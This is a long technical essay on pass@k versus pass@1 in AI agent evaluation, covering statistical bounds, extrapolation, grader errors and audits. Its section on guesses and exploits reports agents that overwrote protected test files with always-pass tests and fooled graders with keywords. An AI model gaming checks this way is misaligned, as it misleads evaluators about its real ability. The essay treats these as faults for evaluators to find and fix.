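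The uniform prior is also a poor choice for estimating the gap, although Hariri and colleagues don't use it that way. After six failures in six runs, it gives a task an expected p of 1/8 and an expected pass@5 of 42%. Applying it to *SWE-agent*'s counts would raise pass@1 from 17.9% to 26.0% and pass@5 from 31.3% to 57%. Most of the increase comes from the 202 tasks that the agent never solved, because under this prior nearly all of them are solvable with a few more attempts.

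### What zero successes prove

A task with no successes in n runs may still have a p well above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

- upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of this result if p = 5% | Chance of this result if p = 1% |
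|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4% | 53% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | almost 0 | 5% |

Three failed runs are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. In Lee's study, 65.0% of model-task pairs failed all three runs, but a pair with a 20% chance of success on each run would do so 51% of the time. Some of those pairs would probably show mixed results if they were run more times.

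Even 64 runs per question, the number Zhai and colleagues used, can miss rare successes. A task with p = 1% has about a 50% chance of going unsolved in 64 runs, but the agent would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Ruling out a p of 1% or more takes about 300 failures in a row. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, that would mean up to 150,000 runs, two and a half times the total in Bjarnason and colleagues' study.

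The bound applies to a task chosen before the runs, but it does not hold for every task on a list of unsolved ones. If a benchmark had 1,000 tasks with p just under 5%, around 40 would go unsolved in 64 runs by chance, and all of those would have a p above the 4.6% bound. The measured boundary therefore depends on the number of runs, so any report of it should always include that number.

### How the gap rises and falls

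The size of the gap is also hard to interpret on its own. For a single task it is

- gap = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^k

The gap is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and it peaks where 1 − p = k^(−1/(k−1)), which is near p = 0.23 for k = 10.

| p | pass@10 | Gap at k = 10 | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 points | 9% |
| 5% | 40% | 35 points | 37% |
| 10% | 65% | 55 points | 61% |
| 23% | 93% | 70 points | 90% |
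| 50% | 99.9% | 50 points | 99.8% |
| 80% | 100% | 20 points | 100% |

When an agent improves from p = 5% to p = 23%, its gap doubles from 35 points to 70. If it then improves to 80%, the gap falls to 20 points. The agent improved both times, so the change in the gap alone doesn't show whether an agent has become better or worse at the task.

Part of the problem is that a strong agent has less room for a gap. An agent with a pass@1 of 80% can gain at most 20 points from more attempts. It helps to divide the gap by the room available, which gives the share of failures recovered:

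- share recovered = (pass@k − pass@1) / (1 − pass@1)

This is the chance that, after a randomly chosen failed first attempt, at least one of k − 1 fresh attempts at the same task succeeds. For a single task it equals 1 − (1 − p)^(k−1), which increases with p.

The two measures can rank agents differently. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a larger gap at k = 5 than Devstral-2 in nano-agent, 18.5 points against 12.7. But DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 was 34.4%, so it recovered 18.5 of a possible 65.6 points, or 28%. Devstral-2's pass@1 was 63.5%, so it recovered 12.7 of a possible 36.5 points, or 35%. Devstral-2 was more consistent overall, but when it failed, more attempts were somewhat more likely to help. Determining whether the 7-point difference is more than noise would require resampling the tasks as above.

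*SWE-agent* had a gap of 13.4 points at k = 5, almost the same as Devstral-2's, but it recovered only 16% of its failures, less than half of Devstral-2's share. The benchmarks differ, so the agents can't be fairly compared, but the figures show that similar gaps can come with very different recovery rates.

The share recovered is very noisy when pass@1 is close to 100%, because it then depends on a handful of failures. It also doesn't separate the two explanations. A share of 28% could mean that every failed task has a modest chance of success on the next attempt, or that some failed tasks are easy to recover and the others are impossible.

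### Predicting larger k

One way to separate these cases is to run hundreds or thousands of attempts. That is usually too expensive with agents, so researchers try to predict the rest of the pass@k curve from its beginning. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out what determines the curve's shape at large k. They wanted to explain why −log(pass@k) fell roughly as a power law (in proportion to k raised to a fixed negative power) in an earlier repeated-sampling study of single-answer problems.

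This was puzzling because the chance that a single task remains unsolved falls much faster than a power law. A task with p = 0.1 has a 0.003% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts, while a task with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance. After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so the curve depends on how many tasks have a p that small.

Schaeffer and colleagues make this precise. Suppose p varies smoothly across tasks and its density near zero, meaning how thickly tasks are packed there, is close to C × p^(a−1) for some constants C and a. Then for large k

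- −log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(a) × k^(−a)

where Γ(a), the gamma function, is a number that does not depend on k. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law at large k implies this density near zero. When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is nearly the share of tasks still unsolved. If a = 1, halving that share takes twice as many attempts, and if a = 0.5 it takes four times as many. For small language models on 128 mathematics problems, the fitted exponents were between 0.19 and 0.37. At an exponent of 0.3, halving takes about ten times as many attempts.

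The theorem assumes that no group of tasks has p exactly zero. Under that assumption, pass@k always approaches 100%, and only the rate varies. If 27% of tasks are impossible for the agent, pass@k instead levels off at 73%, and no power law of this kind holds at large k. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether impossible tasks exist.

The simplest way to extrapolate is to plot −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The points all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law that the straight line assumes may also hold only at values of k beyond those measured, if it holds at all. In the paper's tests, the line often predicted success rates above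 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already fitted a distribution to the success probabilities and calculated the curve from it. On artificial data with a known power law, the relative error of their estimated exponent was about a tenth of that from the straight-line fit. But their method sorts tasks into bins by estimated success rate, and Kazdan and colleagues found that it puts too many tasks near zero and consistently underestimates pass@k at large k.

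Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution directly to the counts of runs and successes. A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), describes how p is spread between 0 and 1. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a sets how many tasks lie close to zero, in the same way as in the theorem. The method finds the values of a and b that make the observed counts most likely, then calculates

- pass@k = 1 − [b/(a+b)] × [(b+1)/(a+b+1)] × … × [(b+k−1)/(a+b+k−1)]

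They combine this with a rule that always gives the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. Easy tasks soon stop receiving attempts, so most runs go to the hard ones that determine the curve at large k. This allocation would bias the estimator based on c and n, which assumes that n is fixed in advance, but the beta fit remains valid.

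In one test, they created 64 artificial tasks with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and predicted pass@1000 from 256 runs, an average of four per task. The root-mean-square error was about 0.4 points with equal runs per task and 0.2 points with their sampling rule, compared with about 17 and 5 points for the earlier binned method. However, the artificial tasks fit their method's assumption perfectly, because an even spread is a beta distribution.

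The tests on real data used mathematics problems, programming contests and prompts that try to make a model misbehave, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each problem to check the predictions. The new method was generally the most accurate, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the alternatives. None of these tests involved agents, and the method requires each attempt to start fresh, without information from earlier failures. Kazdan and colleagues also acknowledge that, with more data, the prediction converges to the pass@k of the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true pass@k.

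One of the paper's examples bears directly on missing capacity. Half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half are impossible, so pass@1000 is 50%. When a small number of attempts is divided equally among the tasks, the method overestimates pass@1000 because it can't distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. The paper's sampling rule corrects this with far fewer attempts because it uses most of them on the impossible half.

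### Two populations that look alike

Two hypothetical agents illustrate the difficulty. For the first, the probability p of solving a task in a single run follows Beta(0.5, 1) across tasks. Every task is possible, but 10% of tasks have p below 0.01 and 1% have p below 0.0001. For the second, 27% of tasks are impossible and p = 0.457 on the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
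|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task possible | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 27% impossible | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

At k = 10, both agents have a gap of 40 points and recover 59% of their failures. With ninety more attempts per task, one agent would solve two-thirds of its remaining unsolved tasks and the other would solve none.

These two agents differ at k = 5, so an evaluator with the whole curve up to k = 10 might tell them apart. In general, though, n runs per task give information only about the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. A population with impossible tasks and one without can have the same values for all of these averages and still differ in pass@k when k is larger than n.

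For example, Beta(0.117, 0.536), with every task assumed possible, fits the counts from *SWE-agent*'s six runs well. A model in which half of all tasks are impossible and p follows Beta(0.416, 0.744) on the others fits about equally well.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@6 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 17.9% | 27.4% | 32.7% | | |
| Every task possible | 17.9% | 27.1% | 32.6% | 51% | 63% |
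| Half impossible | 17.9% | 27.5% | 32.7% | 44% | 48% |

The models differ by at most half a point within the range of the data, but by 15 points at k = 1000.

More runs would help only slowly. Another 20 attempts at each of the 202 unsolved tasks (4,040 runs) should solve about 32 more tasks if every task is possible and about 23 if half are impossible. Chance alone could move either figure by about five, so the result might well fit both models. Five or ten runs per task are enough to estimate the gap at small k, but not to tell whether the agent would occasionally solve the remaining tasks given more attempts or can't solve them at all.

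## Checking that the extra successes are real

The estimates so far assume that the grader is always correct. Grading errors usually distort pass@k more than pass@1, because one false positive in k attempts is enough for a task to count as solved.

### How a small error rate becomes a large gap

Let f be the chance that the grader passes a failed attempt. If an agent can't do a task at all, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes is

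- 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1%, this is 1% for one attempt, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. On a benchmark consisting only of such tasks, the agent would have a 62-point gap between pass@1 and pass@100 without being able to do any of them.

The all-or-nothing agent described earlier always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its true gap is zero at every k. The table shows its measured scores under graders that pass every correct attempt and some failed ones.

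| Failed attempts that pass (f) | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.1% | 30.1% | 30.3% | 30.7% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 36.7% | 74.4% |
| 5% | 33.5% | 45.8% | 58.1% | 99.6% |

A checker error rate of 1% hardly affects pass@1 but more than doubles pass@100. The inflated result also looks like unused sampling diversity, because the pass@k curve rises smoothly and each extra task has only a few successes.

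False positives make up a larger share of the successes on hard tasks. If the grader passes all correct attempts, the share of passing attempts that are wrong is

- f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

With f = 1%, this share is 1% on a task with p = 50%, 16% at p = 5%, and 50% at p = 1%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly argues that, when collecting training data for mathematics, heavy sampling on hard problems gathers incorrect solutions that pass the check.

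These formulas assume that each failed attempt has the same independent chance of being wrongly passed. Some grader faults affect every attempt at a task. If a grader passes everything on 1% of tasks and makes no other mistakes, it adds at most one percentage point to pass@1 and to pass@k, and it can't create a gap between them.

### Tasks that reward doing nothing

The best-known fault of this kind is in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In some of its tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

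The do-nothing agent scores 38% at any k, so it has no gap between pass@1 and pass@k. A real agent can still have a gap on the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. Suppose it wrongly changes the ticket in half of its attempts. Those tasks then contribute 19 points to its pass@1 and 37 points to its pass@5. Some of the 18 extra points may be deserved, since refusing is the right response, but a grader that checks only the database can't distinguish an agent that read the rules and refused from one that crashed.

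The fault persisted after the 2025 audit. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks under τ-bench's released grader. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that an agent that does nothing still gets full marks on 23 airline tasks in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench.

### Weak tests and unstable judges

Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare machine-written graders with official ones, so they first had to find out which official verdicts they could trust. In much of their audit of six agent benchmarks, they damaged a correct solution in a known way and ran the official grader on the result.

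| Benchmark | Confirmed fault | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | Rejects doing nothing but passes a near miss | 33 of 146 |
| DeepSWE | Full marks for a reference patch with one block of changes removed | 36 of 106 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Passes a wrong solution or rejects a right one | 27 of 82 |
| MCP-Atlas | Different verdicts on the same answer | 72 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Passes an output that violates the task | 6 of 33 |
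| TB-Science 0.1 | Passes an output that violates the task | 3 of 39 |

For the last two benchmarks, the table counts only tasks whose reference solution worked in the researchers' environment.

These figures are shares of tasks with a fault, which is different from f. The Terminal-Bench data allow a rough estimate of f for near misses. The official tests rejected 89 altered outputs and passed 44, but 34 of those 44 met the task's requirements. If all 89 rejections were right, the tests passed 10 of 99 bad outputs, or about 10%. The same calculation for TB-Science gives 5 of 105. On the 33 faulty τ²-bench tasks, the grader passed almost half of the near misses. Agents often fail in cruder ways, such as leaving a task half done, so f is probably lower for most real attempts.

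Some graders have basic faults. One grader in Agents' Last Exam checks a data-processing task by comparing five totals, so it gives full marks even when the solution assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

The MCP-Atlas grader, a language model that compares answers with a list of facts, gave different verdicts on identical input even at temperature 0. With such a judge, each extra attempt adds another chance of a lenient verdict. Regrading each saved attempt several times shows how much of the variation comes from the judge. Tests that run code can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues excluded two SWE-bench Verified tasks because the verdict on the same patch changed across three repeats.

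### Guesses and exploits

When answers are short, an agent can pass by guessing. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) measured how well guessing works on 128 competition mathematics problems. Their guesser submitted the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set without reading the problem.

At k = 1000, the guesser solved 73% of the problems, and Llama-3-70B solved 97%. Ten samples from Llama-3-70B followed by 990 guesses solved 91%. All the models in the small Pythia family did worse than the guesser. The researchers also read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found wrong reasoning in nine of them.

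They propose reporting how much of the room above the guesser a model covers:

- normalized pass@k = (model's pass@k − guesser's pass@k) / (1 − guesser's pass@k)

For Llama-3-70B, the formula gives (97 − 73) / (100 − 73), or 89%. It gives the true pass@k exactly if every incorrect attempt on every task has the same probability f of passing and the guesser's score is 1 − (1 − f)^k. For the all-or-nothing agent at f = 1% and k = 100, it corrects 74.4% to 30%. If f differs between tasks, the correction has to be made separately for each task.

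None of these tests involved agents, but agents that answer questions face the same issue. Zhai and colleagues' search agent solved 3.0% of the bridge questions in 64 attempts without searching, so guessing and memory explain little of the 77% it reached with five searches. Comparison questions may be much easier to guess. If a question asks which of two films is older, five random guesses have a 97% chance of including the right answer. The same agent's pass@64 of 82% on comparison questions is therefore hard to interpret without the score from random guessing.

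An agent can also pass by exploiting the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's file system. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the files without the password, replace each test with one that always passes, and score 100%. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, treated the word SLEEP in the database log as proof of one type of attack, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated scores by 32.5 points.

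These exploits can produce a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k, because the agent only has to find the weakness once in k attempts. They may also require skill. In a Terminal-Bench task about programs that fight each other, one agent noticed that the grader played 100 rounds against each opponent without clearing the program's memory. It wrote a program that tried two stock strategies and kept the better one. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) counts this as a loophole, since the task was to design a single strong fighter.

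### Resampling until the tests pass

The argument that imperfect tests limit the value of repeated attempts goes back to Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They studied a system that keeps generating programs until one passes a benchmark's original tests, then submits that program. They checked the submitted programs against much larger hidden test suites, using short Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Most models produced at least 200 samples per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

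The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This limits how much resampling can help. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, more attempts can't raise its accuracy above 80%, so it can't catch up with a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first try.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct submission, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, and in some cases zero, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. Programs for easy problems pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The best number varied a good deal, and was much higher for some models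 when the penalty was small.

The experiments covered single functions, and the researchers left agents to future work. The effect also came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, has since derived an exact formula for this kind of system. If the tests pass every correct attempt, and the system submits a random one of the attempts that pass, its chance of success on a task is

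- (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where s = p + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that an attempt passes, whether or not it is correct. As k grows, the measured pass@k for the task approaches 100%, but the chance of submitting a correct solution approaches only p/s. If p and f are both 1%, that limit is about 50%.

Iyengar also found that f rises with a model's ability. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier result because f is a share of wrong programs, while the earlier rate is a share of passing programs. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, wrong programs make up 12% of the weak model's passing programs and 3% of the strong model's. The strong model is wrong less often, but its wrong programs look more like correct ones. An evaluator who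 compares the gaps of two agents therefore needs to estimate f separately for each.

In competition mathematics, a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning in models' solutions. Flawed solutions were much more common among those counted by pass@k than among those selected by a scoring model, and the selected solutions were flawed more often on harder problems.

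### Right solutions marked wrong

Graders also reject correct work, and the effect on the gap again depends on whether the error is random. If an agent solves a task on 50% of attempts and the grader randomly rejects a fifth of the correct ones, measured pass@1 falls to 40%, while pass@10 falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%. The gap therefore grows by almost 10 points. If the grader rejects every correct solution to a task, the agent scores zero at any k, as it would if it lacked the capacity to solve the task.

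OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent may still pass some of these tasks if it happens to write a solution the tests accept. Bjarnason and colleagues ran their 60,000 attempts on the same benchmark, so such tests may be why their agents never solved some of the tasks.

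A broken environment has the same effect. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, and Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points. When Zhang and colleagues set up Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solutions failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on another 10. An evaluator using that set-up could easily have recorded about half the tasks as unsolvable by any agent.

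Sometimes the grader never runs. τ-bench grades a conversation only if it ends in one of the expected ways. One general-purpose agent often ended it differently, so the benchmark graded only 51% of its runs and recorded the rest as failures. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) replayed the agent's actions through the grader, and the agent's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%.

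### How to audit a gap

Before measuring an agent, the evaluator should run the reference solution on every task, preferably several times. If the solution fails, the task or the environment needs repair. The evaluator should then run a do-nothing agent and a guesser in the same environment and with the same k as the real agent. The guesser can submit common answers on tasks with short answers and take random valid actions on other tasks. If the do-nothing agent passes a task, the evaluator can fix the grader or remove the task for every agent.

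After the runs, someone has to read successful attempts, starting with the tasks that the agent solved only once or twice. In *SWE-agent*'s six runs, the agent solved 24 tasks once and 15 tasks twice. Those 39 tasks account for only 54 of the 323 successful attempts, but for 65% of the gap at k = 5.

Checking a success requires knowing what to look for. *UserSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, uses a 13-item list that includes leaked tests, answers copied from the web, and fixes taken from the project's later history. On this benchmark, a suspicious action makes the score untrustworthy only if it changed the verdict. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on questions about scanned financial records, audited every passing attempt that had visited an outside website.

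Language models can help find faults in graders, but their reports need checking. Zhang and colleagues had one model search the graders of Agents' Last Exam for faults. It reported 723, and a second model, told to reject anything doubtful, dismissed all but 158. The researchers tested 70 of these by running a counterexample for each, and confirmed 36. Most of the other tests were inconclusive.

It is also worth checking a small sample of successes from the other tasks, though this can't prove that the grader is sound. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a check of 25 graded answers that found no false positives, and notes that the true false-positive rate could still be as high as roughly 13%.

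Failures should be audited too, because an audit that removes only false successes will understate what the agent can do. It makes sense to start with the tasks that have no successes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts failed attempts into real agent failures, grader errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide. After a pilot, *TreasuryQA Bench* re-examined every task that no attempt had solved. All the answer keys were right, but three tasks had scans too blurred for anyone to read the answer.

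The last step is to correct the counts and recalculate. Each false success becomes a failure, so c falls and n stays the same. Suppose someone read *SWE-agent*'s attempts and found that all the successes were false in 8 of the 24 tasks with one success and 3 of the 15 with two. Pass@1 would fall from 17.9% to 17.2% and pass@5 from 31.3% to 28.1%. The gap would shrink from 13.4 points to 10.9, so removing 4% of the successes (14 of 323) would remove 18% of the gap.

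## What a large gap can mean

A large gap can have more than one cause, even when the grader is sound and the set-up is clean. It means that on many tasks the agent succeeds in some attempts and fails in others. Researchers disagree about whether the occasional successes show that the agent has the ability to do those tasks. An agent's attempts are also hard to interpret because each one contains many steps.

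### The case for unused diversity

Lee argues that a lack of ability can't explain why an agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others, because the model and the task are the same in every run. Lee attributes the failures to random sampling, calls them reliability failures, and argues that fixing them requires better control of the agent during a run rather than a better model.

The argument is most persuasive for long tasks. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, and at each step the agent has five plausible actions, only one of which is right. An agent choosing at random would complete the task about once in 10^14 attempts. If an agent completes it once in 300, it must have much of the ability the task requires.

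Some evidence suggests that reliability and accuracy can change separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of model development, despite clear gains in capability.

*The Flexibility Trap* (2026), which studies single-answer reasoning rather than agents, treats a high pass@k as a sign that the model's sampling distribution contains a correct line of reasoning, which reinforcement learning can find and strengthen. If a model still fails after a vast number of samples, the paper treats the problem as one the model cannot solve. Bjarnason and colleagues make a weaker claim about agents, describing pass@k only as an optimistic bound on performance.

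The main weakness of Lee's argument is that it would also apply to guessing. A program that picks random answers succeeds on some runs and fails on others, even though its ability and the task stay the same. Mixed results therefore show that an agent can produce a success, but not whether the success came from skill or chance.

The number of runs also affects which failures look like reliability failures. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each run, three runs will usually all fail, which suggests a lack of ability. Twenty runs of the same task will give mixed results 64% of the time. If one success in 20 attempts is enough to show ability, Kimi-K3 would count as capable of almost every task in Li and colleagues' benchmark, because it failed all 20 attempts on only about 6% of them.

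### The case for missing capacity

An agent that rarely succeeds at a task may be succeeding by chance. Someone who enters random codes on a three-digit lock has a 63% chance of opening it within 1,000 tries without knowing the code. One success in 300 attempts is consistent with a success rate per attempt anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%, so it doesn't show that the agent could repeat the result in a reasonable number of tries.

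In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, the agent beat the strongest baseline on the main part of a task in 1 of 15 full runs. Even if we treat the tasks as equally hard, the 95% interval for the success rate is 0.2% to 32%. The successful run shows that the agent can beat the baseline, but gives little idea of how often to expect it.

A more specific version of this argument is that agents can't recognise the right path. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. The paper also tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in the software and computer-use runs. The best results were 26.8% and 32.3%, respectively.

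The information needed to notice an error is often available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures depend on Claude's reading of the runs, but they suggest that many agents fail to use evidence they already have.

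However, choosing the best of several finished runs is easier than locating a first mistake, and a separate model can do it. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model that scores runs, and used it to select among an agent's attempts. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench by 8.4 points, to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench (2.4 points, to 78.0%) and on BixBench, a set of biology data-analysis tasks (3.1 points, to 53.2%). The agents had not changed, so their attempts already included the extra correct runs.

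Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as the agent. In these tests, the model was more likely to produce a correct run over several attempts than in a single one, and Scout helped with choosing among the runs. A developer who can add a good selector may care mainly about what the model can produce, but a user who runs the agent alone also needs it to choose well.

### A mixture that differs by task

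Most of the evidence on agents fits a mixture of the two explanations. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 12 tasks every time, another 12 only sometimes and the remaining 63 never. The 12 tasks with mixed results account for the whole gap between its pass@1 of 19.3% and its pass@5 of 27.6%.

The paper also splits the variance of Sonnet's scores into 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within tasks. For pass/fail results, the variance within tasks equals the gap at k = 2. The gap therefore measures how much an agent's results vary when it repeats a task, whatever the reason.

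*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses an example to distinguish two ways an agent can get worse. An agent that used to solve nine of ten tasks on all four attempts now succeeds on 24 of its 40 attempts. It may solve six tasks every time and never solve the other four, which the paper calls a drop in capability. Or it may solve nine tasks on some but not all attempts and never solve the tenth, which the paper calls a drop in reliability. Pass@1 is 60% in both cases, but pass@4 is 60% in the first and 90% in the second.

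The five strongest real models in that paper showed both kinds of drop on a harder version of the tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference between pass@4 and pass^4 grew from 9 points on the baseline version to 27 points on the harder one.

The mixture also varies by type of task, which a single benchmark-wide gap would hide. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, sorts its tasks into tiers labelled go, divert and stop. GPT-6 Astra had equal pass^3 and pass@3 on the stop tier, so it solved each task there either every time or never. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the stop tier and steadier on the go tier, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. On the divert tier, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

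The objection to the mixture view is that it can fit any result unless its supporters specify which failures have which cause. Sorting whole tasks by cause may not be enough, because one task can involve both causes. Suppose an agent reliably handles nineteen steps of a task but must also choose among five similar customer records, and picks one at random, so its p is 20%. It has most of the ability the task requires but lacks the knowledge needed for one decision.

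Even consistent failure doesn't always show a lack of ability. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on workflows that use web services, with five attempts per task. Every model failed all five attempts at 18 of the tasks. A reference solution did pass, but the instructions omitted some steps that the grader checked. Wan and colleagues leave open whether this omission or the models' limits caused the failures.

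### A boundary that excludes almost nothing

One way to settle which tasks an agent can do is to imagine unlimited attempts. Zhai and colleagues define the capability boundary at interaction budget T as the set of tasks for which

- the limit of pass@(k,T), as k grows without bound, is above zero

For a single task, this limit is 1 if p is above zero and 0 if p is zero. The definition therefore includes every task with any chance of success, however small.

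Under plain sampling, an agent given enough attempts will eventually complete almost any task that can be completed within T steps. A language model converts its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Lowering the temperature to 0.7, the value Zhai and colleagues used, makes unlikely tokens rarer but still possible. Any text within the length limit can therefore appear, unless rounding in the computer reduces its probability to zero.

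Even an untrained model with random weights would have the same boundary as the best agent available, given the same tools and limits, so training could neither expand nor shrink that boundary. Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring which tasks each agent solved in 64 attempts.

The definition rules out little. On the question about a film director's nationality, an agent that can't make the second search can still guess a country. If it guesses uniformly among 200 countries, its p is 0.5% and its pass@64 is 27%. The task therefore lies inside the boundary even without the second search, although that search makes a large practical difference.

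Truncated sampling can create a real boundary. A common method, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%, and discards the rest. Suppose a task depends on one token, with every other step certain to succeed, and the model gives the wrong token a probability of 96% and the right one 4%. Plain sampling gives a pass@64 of 93%, but top-p at 95% discards the right token, so pass@k is zero for every k. Because the boundary depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, any report of it should include those settings.

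A useful boundary needs a limit on effort. One option is to fix k and a required chance of success. For example, an agent needs a success rate per attempt, p, of at least 1.1% to have an even chance of solving a task within 64 attempts. Another option is to limit the cost. If an attempt costs $2 and p is 1%, each success costs $200 on average, before the cost of checking which attempt succeeded. If a person would do the task for $50, the agent is not a practical alternative.

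Training has a similar limit. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) explain that a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer fails. If p = 0.1%, eight samples include at least one success only 0.8% of the time. A model can therefore be capable of producing a correct answer, but too rarely to learn from it efficiently. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured pass@k on mathematics only up to k = 32, which they consider large enough to capture exploration.

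A chance baseline is also necessary when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) tested a small model on probability questions whose answers took only 30 values. The model reached 100% pass@k at k = 8,192, but guessing at random among those values would already give 89% at k = 64. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for the same reason.

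Dragoi and colleagues propose replacing the unlimited boundary with a required level of reliability:

- Cover@τ = share of tasks with p of at least τ

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and larger k gives more weight to low thresholds. At k = 64, thresholds below 5% carry 96% of the weight. On a group of mathematics tests, the same small model had a Cover@0.2 of 14.94% but a Cover@0.8 of 1.10%.

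The same measure works for agents. In *SWE-agent*'s six runs, the agent solved 32.7% of tasks at least once, 19.7% in at least half the runs and 10.7% in at least five. Six runs give only a rough estimate of p for any one task, but these figures together describe the agent better than a single cutoff at one success.

### How errors compound over steps

On long tasks, a modest difference in skill can look like a difference in kind. If a task has N steps that must all go right, and each goes right independently with probability r, then an attempt succeeds with probability p = r^N. The table shows the results for twenty steps.

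| Chance that each step goes right | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 36% | 89% | nearly 100% |
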